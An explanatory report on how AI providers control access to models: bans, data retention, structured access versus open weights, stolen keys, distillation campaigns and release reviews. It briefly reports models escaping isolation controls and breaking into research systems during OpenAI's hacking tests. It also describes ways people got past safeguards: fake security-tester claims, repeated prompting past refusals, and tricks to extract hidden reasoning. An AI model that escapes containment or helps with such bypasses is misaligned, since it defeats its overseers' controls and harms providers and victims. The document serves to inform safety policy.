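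A ban ends one account's access, but the user may open another account, steal someone else's key or move to another provider. It also can't take back what the model has already written. Shutting off a stolen key interrupts service for the customer who owns it. Automatic bans can also quickly hit people who have done nothing wrong, as happened to players of AI Dungeon in 2021.

Because offenders move between companies, providers also tell others what they find. Anthropic uses its investigations to improve its own classifiers and shares some findings with governments and security partners. It also contributed results from its study of 832 banned accounts to the annual data breach report by Verizon, an American telecoms company. OpenAI (2025) says its partners include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and the British and American government institutes that test models.

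Sharing reports of misuse helps most when another company can recognise the same fake websites or malicious programs in its own records. It is slower than a classifier because someone has to investigate first, and it doesn't help if the other company ignores the reports. It is also risky for the people named, who may never find out about a mistaken report to another company or the police, whereas they can appeal against a mistaken ban.

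The rules are strictest for images of child sexual abuse, which American law requires providers to report. Anthropic compares images uploaded to its own products with databases of known abuse images. This method rarely flags an innocent image, but it misses abuse images that aren't in the databases. OpenAI uses a classifier, which can detect new images but also makes mistakes, so a person reviews what it flags.

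### Who keeps the records, and who reads them

A provider must keep a record of an account's requests to look for patterns across them, but customers with confidential data often don't want it to. The main arrangements for business customers are meant to balance these needs in different ways.

| Arrangement | What remains after a request | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, by default | Prompts, answers and classifier results, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI's automated systems and human reviewers |
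| OpenAI's API, zero retention | Normally no text or images, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Reviewers, for those images only |
| OpenAI's API, "Safety Retention" | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | OpenAI's automated systems and human reviewers |
| Anthropic's strongest models, under its June 2026 rule | Prompts and answers, normally for 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
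| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Records in the customer's own cloud storage | Automated systems and the customer's staff |

OpenAI can move a zero-retention customer to Safety Retention for particular models if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, which also alerts a customer who is misusing the models.

Until 2026, Anthropic in most cases stored none of the text that businesses with zero-retention agreements exchanged with its models. It did keep its classifiers' results, so it could count an account's flags but not read the text that had caused them. In the invented example, Anthropic could have applied the three-flag rule but could not have told the toxicology lecturer from a poisoner.

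In June 2026 Anthropic ended this arrangement for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that can be detected only by looking across many requests. Anthropic promised that its staff could not normally read the records, that a tamper-proof log would record every time someone did, and that it would usually delete everything after 30 days. Records kept that long would cover all of the criminals' three weeks with a stolen key, but only part of a slower operation.

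Many businesses, particularly in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. In August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models, using the system that searches for patterns in records its staff can't read. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's policy. Within two weeks Anthropic had dropped its rule, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

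Its replacement works on a similar principle. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that search records in the customer's own storage for signs of cyberattacks, biological misuse or stolen keys. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. A bank will probably take a stolen key seriously, since it is the victim, but a customer that is misusing the model would receive the warning about its own behaviour. OpenAI's system handles that case better, because OpenAI learns the type and severity of the problem and can act on it. Its staff can't read the text to check whether the alarm is false, but the customer can appeal and choose to show OpenAI the relevant records.

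Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. For those customers, it gave up, at least temporarily, a form of detection that it had called necessary three months earlier. The risk may have been small if these customers were mostly large, well-known companies. But such companies also have API keys worth stealing, and Anthropic says stolen keys are hard to detect without monitoring their use.

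Ordinary users of chat products don't get these choices and, unlike a bank, can't negotiate over who reads their prompts. Anthropic already kept the conversations of its consumer customers, including those who use Claude Code on a personal plan, and OpenAI's new system does not cover consumer plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes.

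## Does keeping a model behind an API prevent misuse?

Keeping a model behind an API prevents some misuse and makes much of the rest slower, riskier or more expensive. It also lets the provider ban people, change its rules and collect evidence after release, which no developer can do with downloaded weights. But people have evaded these controls with false identities and stolen keys, and rival companies have trained their own models on its answers. The protection is also temporary, because open-weight models match the model's abilities within months.

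### The argument for structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for keeping a model behind an API because a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and it also does practical work, such as writing the end of an essay. A company can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

Sharing only part of the information works well for facts. For example, a government can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other facts secret. It works badly for know-how, because people either know too little to use a technology at all or know enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the final code needed to generate replies. Users could generate no text unless they found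 substitute code online, which let them generate anything the model was able to write.

A developer can't take back information it has released, and anyone who receives it can pass it on. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can allow or refuse each use and change that decision later. Laboratories that print DNA to order already work this way. They keep the printer and screen each order in case someone wants to build a weapon.

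Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who can use a model and for what. A developer who doesn't want a model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from its training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from bypassing the use controls by changing the model or building their own version. They include keeping the weights secret, protecting the servers and limiting how many requests each customer can send.

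By this standard, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not just propaganda, and anyone who downloaded one could retrain it. Shevlane also looked at ways to protect weights on a user's own computer, such as encrypting them or making the model fail if someone alters it, but thought this would be difficult.

A weak point in the argument is that customers can keep every answer the tool gives them, and some answers are working programs. With enough answers, a customer can train another model. Shevlane knew about that danger and suggested the limit on requests partly to prevent it.

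### What providers gained from control

OpenAI said in 2020 that an API would let it respond to misuse, and the bans and investigations since then show that it does. There is also some evidence that API controls can keep people away from a provider's strongest models. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the US had hidden their location and was using Claude to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages, but only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimated that the help was mostly clerical, but can't know whether the researcher took the harder questions to another company.

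Records of API use also give investigators evidence. One researcher in a state programme used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the search exposed the work of many people who had done nothing dangerous, although they may have broken Anthropic's rules on location.

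A ban can come too late, though. Anthropic believes that a consultant in Mali, working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant had no effect on it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic could still refuse to help build later versions.

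### False identities and shared accounts

Controls on use depend on knowing who the user is, and resellers make that difficult. People in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can buy access from a reseller, who opens accounts under false names and passes customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic found one such account through a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application took about an hour, but more than a dozen unrelated customers had used the account to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

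When a reseller's customers share one account, it is harder for the provider to detect misuse by looking for patterns across requests. The provider sees requests from a virologist, a programmer and perhaps a student mixed together, and may ban all of them for what one did. The virologist can then buy access through the reseller's next account.

Resellers also supplied Claude to a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks in April 2026. It also paid real people to make video calls so that the apps would seem genuine. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange showed that users were paying under false pretences. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it had to investigate the whole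 business to understand the deception.

### Stolen keys

Other people gain access with a real customer's credentials. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images, and that thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

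Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December and in February 2025 named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, some members wrote the software, others adapted it and sold access, and users made the images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group got past the service's safeguards and made thousands of harmful images.

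A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on, and members began blaming one another online. Microsoft could also sue under an American law against computer intrusion, because the group had used its computers. Someone who makes the same images with a downloaded model doesn't break into anything, though other laws may apply. The API gave Microsoft more ways to respond, but Microsoft took five months to file the lawsuit after discovering the abuse.

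By 2026 the trade in stolen API keys had grown into what Anthropic calls a criminal AI supply chain. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks that are billed to the owner and look like the owner's activity. An activist who broke into a platform for political campaigns used only stolen keys for a month. The activist's software searched public files for keys, tested them and switched between them, so the requests blended in with the owners' own.

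Some sellers cheat their own customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, sent the requests to a different model and installed software that stole the customers' real Claude logins. The group then sold the logins to other resellers.

Another group tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It first tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing keys for several providers, then attacked about 30 more AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model, and all failed. Anthropic says the thieves in these cases took all the keys from its customers and never broke into Anthropic's own systems. In Shevlane's terms, the controls on copying the weights worked, but the controls on use failed because thousands of customers held keys that could be stolen.

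### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A company may do this to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. Anthropic objects to large, secret campaigns to distill Claude, and since February 2026 it has attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese companies and published totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
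|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods differ, so the daily averages are fairer to compare than the totals. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are based on the assumption that the count covers all three months. Not every exchange produced training data, since Zhipu also had Claude grade answers and Alibaba used it to help build its training systems.

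Limits on requests per account do little against a company with thousands of accounts. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. An ordinary user might send more. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another group.

The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer, because it can be used to train another model to solve problems. Alibaba added an instruction to each request telling Claude to write out its reasoning in full. Anthropic had tried to protect the reasoning by sending customers a coded reference instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Anthropic has since added further protections and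 now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

Stronger safeguards helped in one case, but they protected only the model that had them. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its records. Beijing has rejected related accusations by American intelligence agencies, according to The Next Web. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without Claude. But Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a model can improve a great deal from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

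The main misuse concern is that a copied model can have some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI also publish weights, so anyone may be able to download abilities that Anthropic had offered only through an API.

### What happened when weights became public

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, further trained an open-weight model called GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to run bots that posted thousands of racist and otherwise offensive messages on the same board. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face later blocked downloads, but people who already had a copy could keep it.

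McGuffie and Newhouse had produced similar text with GPT-3 two years earlier by giving it only a few examples. OpenAI could have closed their account, but nobody could stop Kilcher's bots by withdrawing GPT-J. Kilcher's experiment illustrates this loss of control well, but it is a poor measure of added harm because the board was already full of such posts.

Meta tried a compromise in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted a link that let anyone download them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the release to show how hard it is to restrict who has a model's weights. Shevlane had warned about this in 2022. We know little about what people did with the leaked copies, because Meta couldn't monitor their use.

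The models that people can download in 2026 are far more capable than earlier ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they take to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. In May the research group Epoch AI had put the average gap since January at four months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government institute, found a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4. The gap depends on the model and the test, and it changes with each release.

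Averages can also hide differences between skills. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap at the upper end of AISI's July range. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test of offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

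Safeguards did little to stop AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got an answer after a few repeated attempts. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. Running these models can also be cheap. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek, at advertised prices.

AISI sees the time between the release of a restricted model and the arrival of a similar one without controls as a chance for defenders to prepare. A company that restricts its strongest hacking model may give software makers a few months to find and fix weaknesses. That is useful if they make the repairs, but a hospital that takes a year to update its computers gains much less.

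### Harm compared with what?

Showing that an open-weight model can do something harmful isn't enough to show that publishing it was a mistake. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the important quantity is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other technology. They propose six steps for assessing it, which also work for the hotelier who wants two hundred fake reviews:

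1. Identify the threat. A small hotel with little money wants to deceive travellers.
2. Find out how much of this happens already. Hotels can write fake reviews by hand or pay someone to do it.
3. Look at existing defences. Travel sites can filter text and check accounts.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk. It makes the reviews cheaper, but the hotel still has to post them from believable accounts.
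5. Consider how easily people can defend against the added risk. A site could accept reviews only from guests who booked through it.
6. State what remains uncertain, such as how many fake reviews the site already misses.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but they couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk. For example, a model may give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so does the internet. Two studies available at the time had found that language models gave people little more of the information needed for a biological attack than an internet search did.

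The test sometimes counts against publishing weights. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. People could already make them with Photoshop, but an image model trained on a particular person makes it much easier for those without skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so it is almost impossible to stop them from spreading. An API can make a difference here. Members of the Azure group needed stolen keys and special software to make such images, and Microsoft could take legal action against them.

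In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk when used to find security flaws in software. They knew of no case in which criminals had used open models for this, and defenders could use the same tools. That judgement now looks out of date. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. This suggests defenders may have less time than before to get fixes to users, though it isn't evidence that criminals are carrying out such attacks.

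The choice of comparison can also make a large risk look small. If each new open model is compared only with the last one, developers can always justify the next release as only slightly more dangerous, but twenty increases of 5% would raise the risk by about 165%. Comparing every model with those available on a fixed date avoids this, but then the developer of the latest model gets the blame for what earlier models already made possible. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend comparing open weights with API access, without assuming that an API's safeguards work.

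### The case for open weights

Some critics object that structured access gives a few companies too much power. Whoever controls a model decides alone what everyone may do with it, as OpenAI did when it banned romantic chatbots. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let more people make such decisions and help smaller companies compete.

Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. An expert organisation could also host models from many developers. Publishing the weights gives everyone the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it, and those who already have power may benefit most. If handcuffs become widely available, the police can make more arrests, but other people still can't. Similarly, an employee can't use AI surveillance software to monitor the boss at work.

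The reply is strongest for technologies like surveillance, though the case in Mali shows its limits. Shevlane hoped structured access could keep AI from governments that would use it for repression, but Anthropic discovered the Malian project only after Claude had helped build it. The reply is weaker for small groups that want a model for themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose sick cassava plants on phones with no signal. They probably couldn't rent models like these from a large company.

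Such models are also unlikely to help anyone attack a hospital. A government could restrict only the publication of models with dangerous capabilities, so the two sides disagree mainly about how capable a model must be to count as dangerous and who should decide. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Keeping the weights private also hinders outside researchers, who need them for several kinds of safety research, including some of AISI's own. Without the weights, they can't repeat an experiment after the provider has withdrawn the model. Shevlane suggested that researchers could send their analysis software to the provider, which would run it and return the results. This would help with some studies, but the provider would still choose who gets to do research on its product. Publishing the weights wouldn't be enough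 for every study either, because tracing the source of a model's biases may also require the training data.

Developers who use an API also depend on rules that the provider can change. Shevlane counts this power to change the rules as an advantage of an API, since nobody can foresee every kind of misuse. But it was a serious drawback for the chatbot developer whose product OpenAI stopped allowing halfway through the project. A company that downloads a model can use the same version for years and keep confidential text on its own computers, so a hospital wouldn't have to negotiate over what the provider stores. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers had no such protection. Anthropic found that both companies had secretly passed some customers' requests, including passwords and surveillance data, to Claude.

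Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a 2026 breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is probably right about organisations with good security staff, but many have none, and Papadatos's objection probably holds for them.

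### Comparisons that nobody can make yet

Most published cases of misuse involve APIs, chat products and coding agents, but misuse of downloaded models mostly goes unrecorded, so these cases don't show that hosted models are more dangerous. A fair comparison would need the same model in hosted and downloadable forms, with similar users and a reliable count of the harm. Kimi K3's eleven days of hosted-only access came close to allowing one, but the period was short, and victims of an attack rarely know which model the attacker used.

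Researchers also don't know how many people give up after a ban. The bird flu researcher settled for weaker models, and Zhipu switched to another company's models, but providers usually can't see what people do after being banned. An API prevents a lot of harm if most of them give up, but it protects the provider's reputation more than the public if they mostly download an open-weight model instead.

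Some of the missing evidence may already exist. Companies that host open-weight models know which ones their customers are running. They could investigate misuse and publish what they find, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Reports from these hosts wouldn't cover people who run models at home, but they would show whether users do different things with an open-weight model when someone can still ban them.

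## How do providers decide who gets a new model?

Providers now test a new model for dangerous abilities before release and use the results to help decide whether to offer it to everyone, to vetted organisations or only to their own staff. In 2020 OpenAI relied more on giving GPT-3 to a few users and watching what they did, which is safe only if early harm is easy to notice and fix. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, and gave it to chosen security partners instead of the public. Later that year Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable of their time. European and Californian laws now require some testing and reporting, but companies still make most release decisions themselves.

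### Learning from small releases

Iterative deployment is staged release in which the provider uses what it learns at each step to change the model, the rules or the next release. OpenAI argued for it in 2022, after almost two years of selling access to GPT-3. The company assessed risks before a launch, started with a private beta, tried out new uses with a few customers and reviewed incidents afterwards. It argued that by deploying its models it had learned "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about misuse.

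The medical spam and racist role-play that OpenAI found support this argument, because researchers can only test for misuse they have thought of. OpenAI also found that academic tests often missed the problems it saw among its customers. Some tests measured only one kind of bias, such as linking certain jobs to one gender. Others used multiple-choice questions, although customers were using the model to write text.

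The drawback is that a company learns this way only after someone has misused the model. That may be acceptable while the harm is small, visible and reversible. Medical spam roughly met those conditions, since it did limited damage and OpenAI could spot it and ban the sender. But AI Dungeon had run on GPT-3 for about nine months before OpenAI's monitoring detected sexual stories involving children. There is also no sign that OpenAI ever noticed the bot that gave advice about suicide on Reddit.

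Some later harms were also harder to undo. Banning the consultant in Mali did not shut down the surveillance system that Claude had helped build. When criminals can take over a victim's cloud systems in three hours, a provider that checks its logs the next morning may learn a lot, but too late to help the victim.

OpenAI said in a footnote to its 2022 account that some models will benefit more than others from study before release. It also expected more powerful systems to take longer to evaluate, at the expense of immediate profits. Solaiman warned that waiting for long-term evidence of the consequences isn't feasible for high-risk systems, so companies have to decide with incomplete information.

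Tests before release work best for dangers that someone can describe in advance, such as a model's ability to find unknown flaws in a web browser. Small releases are better at revealing misuse that depends on what people want. For example, a laboratory test probably would not have shown how many people wanted to act out racist fantasies with GPT-3. Providers now use both methods, and they give early access to fewer people when tests suggest a model is more dangerous.

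### Thresholds and reviews

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while it develops the model, even if it has no plans to release it. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require, but OpenAI's top management can reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

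Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might qualify because of its hacking ability, and two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

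OpenAI still released Astra to the public, with stronger safeguards. Crossing a threshold therefore changes what OpenAI must do before a release but doesn't rule the release out. Much depends on the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI decides what it means.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the reviews a model must pass before public release. A model starts in research, moves to everyday use by staff and then goes on sale. Both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before each move, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

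Before staff can use a model in their normal work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to bypass security limits and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves. Before a public release, OpenAI runs automated attacks on the model and publishes the results of its safety tests. Outsiders also test the most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release.

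Use by staff is a small release, and it can show how a model behaves in real work. It shows much less about misuse, because OpenAI's employees are unlikely to attempt crimes such as extorting money from a hospital. After a public release, OpenAI therefore also looks across accounts for users who misuse the model.

Release reviews can't prevent harm that happens before them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in July 2026, when the company was testing the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. No customer was involved. The incident is a good argument for requiring safeguards during development, as the Critical threshold does.

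The reviews also depend on who carries them out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. In November, OpenAI announced that four outside groups would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The groups may notice a careless review, but under OpenAI's framework, management still makes the final decision.

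### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

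One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

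Anthropic described these flaws after developers had fixed them. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal those details to attackers, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic knew about the flaw when it published the original code.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The partners used it through an API to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

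| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing began with Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded the project | About 150 more organisations |
| June | Fable 5 launched, with filters on risky subjects | The public |
| June | Mythos 5 replaced the preview | A small group of vetted partners |
| 6 October | A verification programme for security professionals expanded | Security teams that apply and qualify |
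| November | Mythos 5.2 launched | Vetted security and biology organisations |

The public got a restricted model of this class after about two months. Anthropic had said in April that it needed better safeguards first and would test them on a less dangerous model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ in how much the safeguards block. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference there, but they matter much more to someone who works on viruses or computer security.

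US export controls at one point made Mythos 5 unavailable, and Anthropic later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. A partner that relied on the model for its defences could therefore lose access because of a government decision.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. This is strong evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but partners also have to fix the flaws they find. The average was about 200 per partner, which would take a partner 40 weeks to fix if it could fix five a week.

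Partners may not have had that long. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that AISI estimated for hacking, partners had 17 to 30 weeks before anyone could download a similar model. At five repairs a week, the partner in the example would have fixed 85 to 150 of its 200 flaws by then.

### Verified access for professionals

Security researchers and biologists often need answers that a public model's filters block. Anthropic lets security teams apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels of access since October 2026. Members get Anthropic's most capable models with fewer classifiers blocking their requests. Project Glasswing's partners moved to a level called Specialized Access. A separate programme serves life scientists.

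OpenAI has similar schemes, Daybreak for computer defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. Like AISI, it wants defenders to use the time before attackers have comparable tools, a period it calls the "defender's window".

Attackers and defenders use the same hacking skills, so verifying users works better than applying a single filter to everyone. The extortionist who posed as a security tester only had to write a false claim in an instruction file. Under a verification programme, the provider requires evidence before lifting its filters, so lying takes more work. The provider can also keep strict filters for the public without stopping all legitimate research.

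But verification applies to an organisation, which may employ thousands of people. An employee could misuse the access, or a thief could steal the organisation's API key. A stolen key with fewer filters is worth more than an ordinary one, so a provider has more reason to monitor these accounts. Until Anthropic's new monitoring system is ready, though, some members of the security programme can use Mythos with zero retention, so the accounts with the weakest filters may currently leave the fewest records.

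### Favoured customers

Providers that choose who gets a model also exclude everyone else, which strengthens the objection that structured access gives a few companies too much power. Solaiman adds that large AI companies are often based in Western countries, while their decisions affect people all over the world.

Project Glasswing shows why this worries people. Most of its launch partners were very large American companies. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors as well as helping them defend against hackers. The five-person firm with the writing assistant also has a website to protect, but it would have had little chance of joining.

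Such a firm still benefits when someone repairs Linux or a web browser, because it uses the same software as everyone else. This is the best argument for giving access first to the companies that maintain widely used programs. But those repairs don't fix mistakes in the firm's own code, which nobody in the project was checking. By June the project had reached organisations in more than 15 countries, and Anthropic now charges about a third as much for Mythos 5.2 as it did for the preview. Both changes made access less exclusive, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

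Other critics see restricted access and calls for regulation as self-serving. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how good it is. Strict rules can also favour big companies, which have the staff to comply with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning shaping rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture that November, Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*.

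The accusation of hype is weak for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic named real flaws in well-known programs and the programs' developers fixed them. Willison, the developer who had put the cost of rebuilding GPT-2 at $20, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting the model sounded necessary. Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, since a rule can benefit both the public and the company that asked for it. Mandatory outside tests would burden a small company more than they would burden Anthropic, unless the rule exempted less capable models.

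### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though news reports sometimes treated them as one. The first concerns release: Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause lasts until the classifiers improve. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage about the classifiers.

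In a second delay, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The training delay gives Anthropic more time to prepare, but only the release pause directly affects who can misuse a finished model.

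Anthropic paused the release of its next model because its safeguards weren't good enough. The pause came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when disappointing investors would have been awkward. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the share price rose anyway. Launching later can still mean lost sales, though.

The pause probably has a modest effect on misuse. Anthropic's existing models are still available and competitors can still release new ones, so the pause prevents only the harm that a new Claude model would have added. It could have a larger effect if other companies copied it, as Amodei hopes. Anthropic itself decides when its classifiers are good enough, although it has given some outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

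Some critics think Anthropic has done far too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland mainly worries that people won't be able to control very advanced AI, and keeping a model from the public does little about that if its developer keeps using it to build the next one.

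### Legal duties and promises

Two laws now apply to the release of frontier models. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

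| Rule | Is it binding? | At release | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
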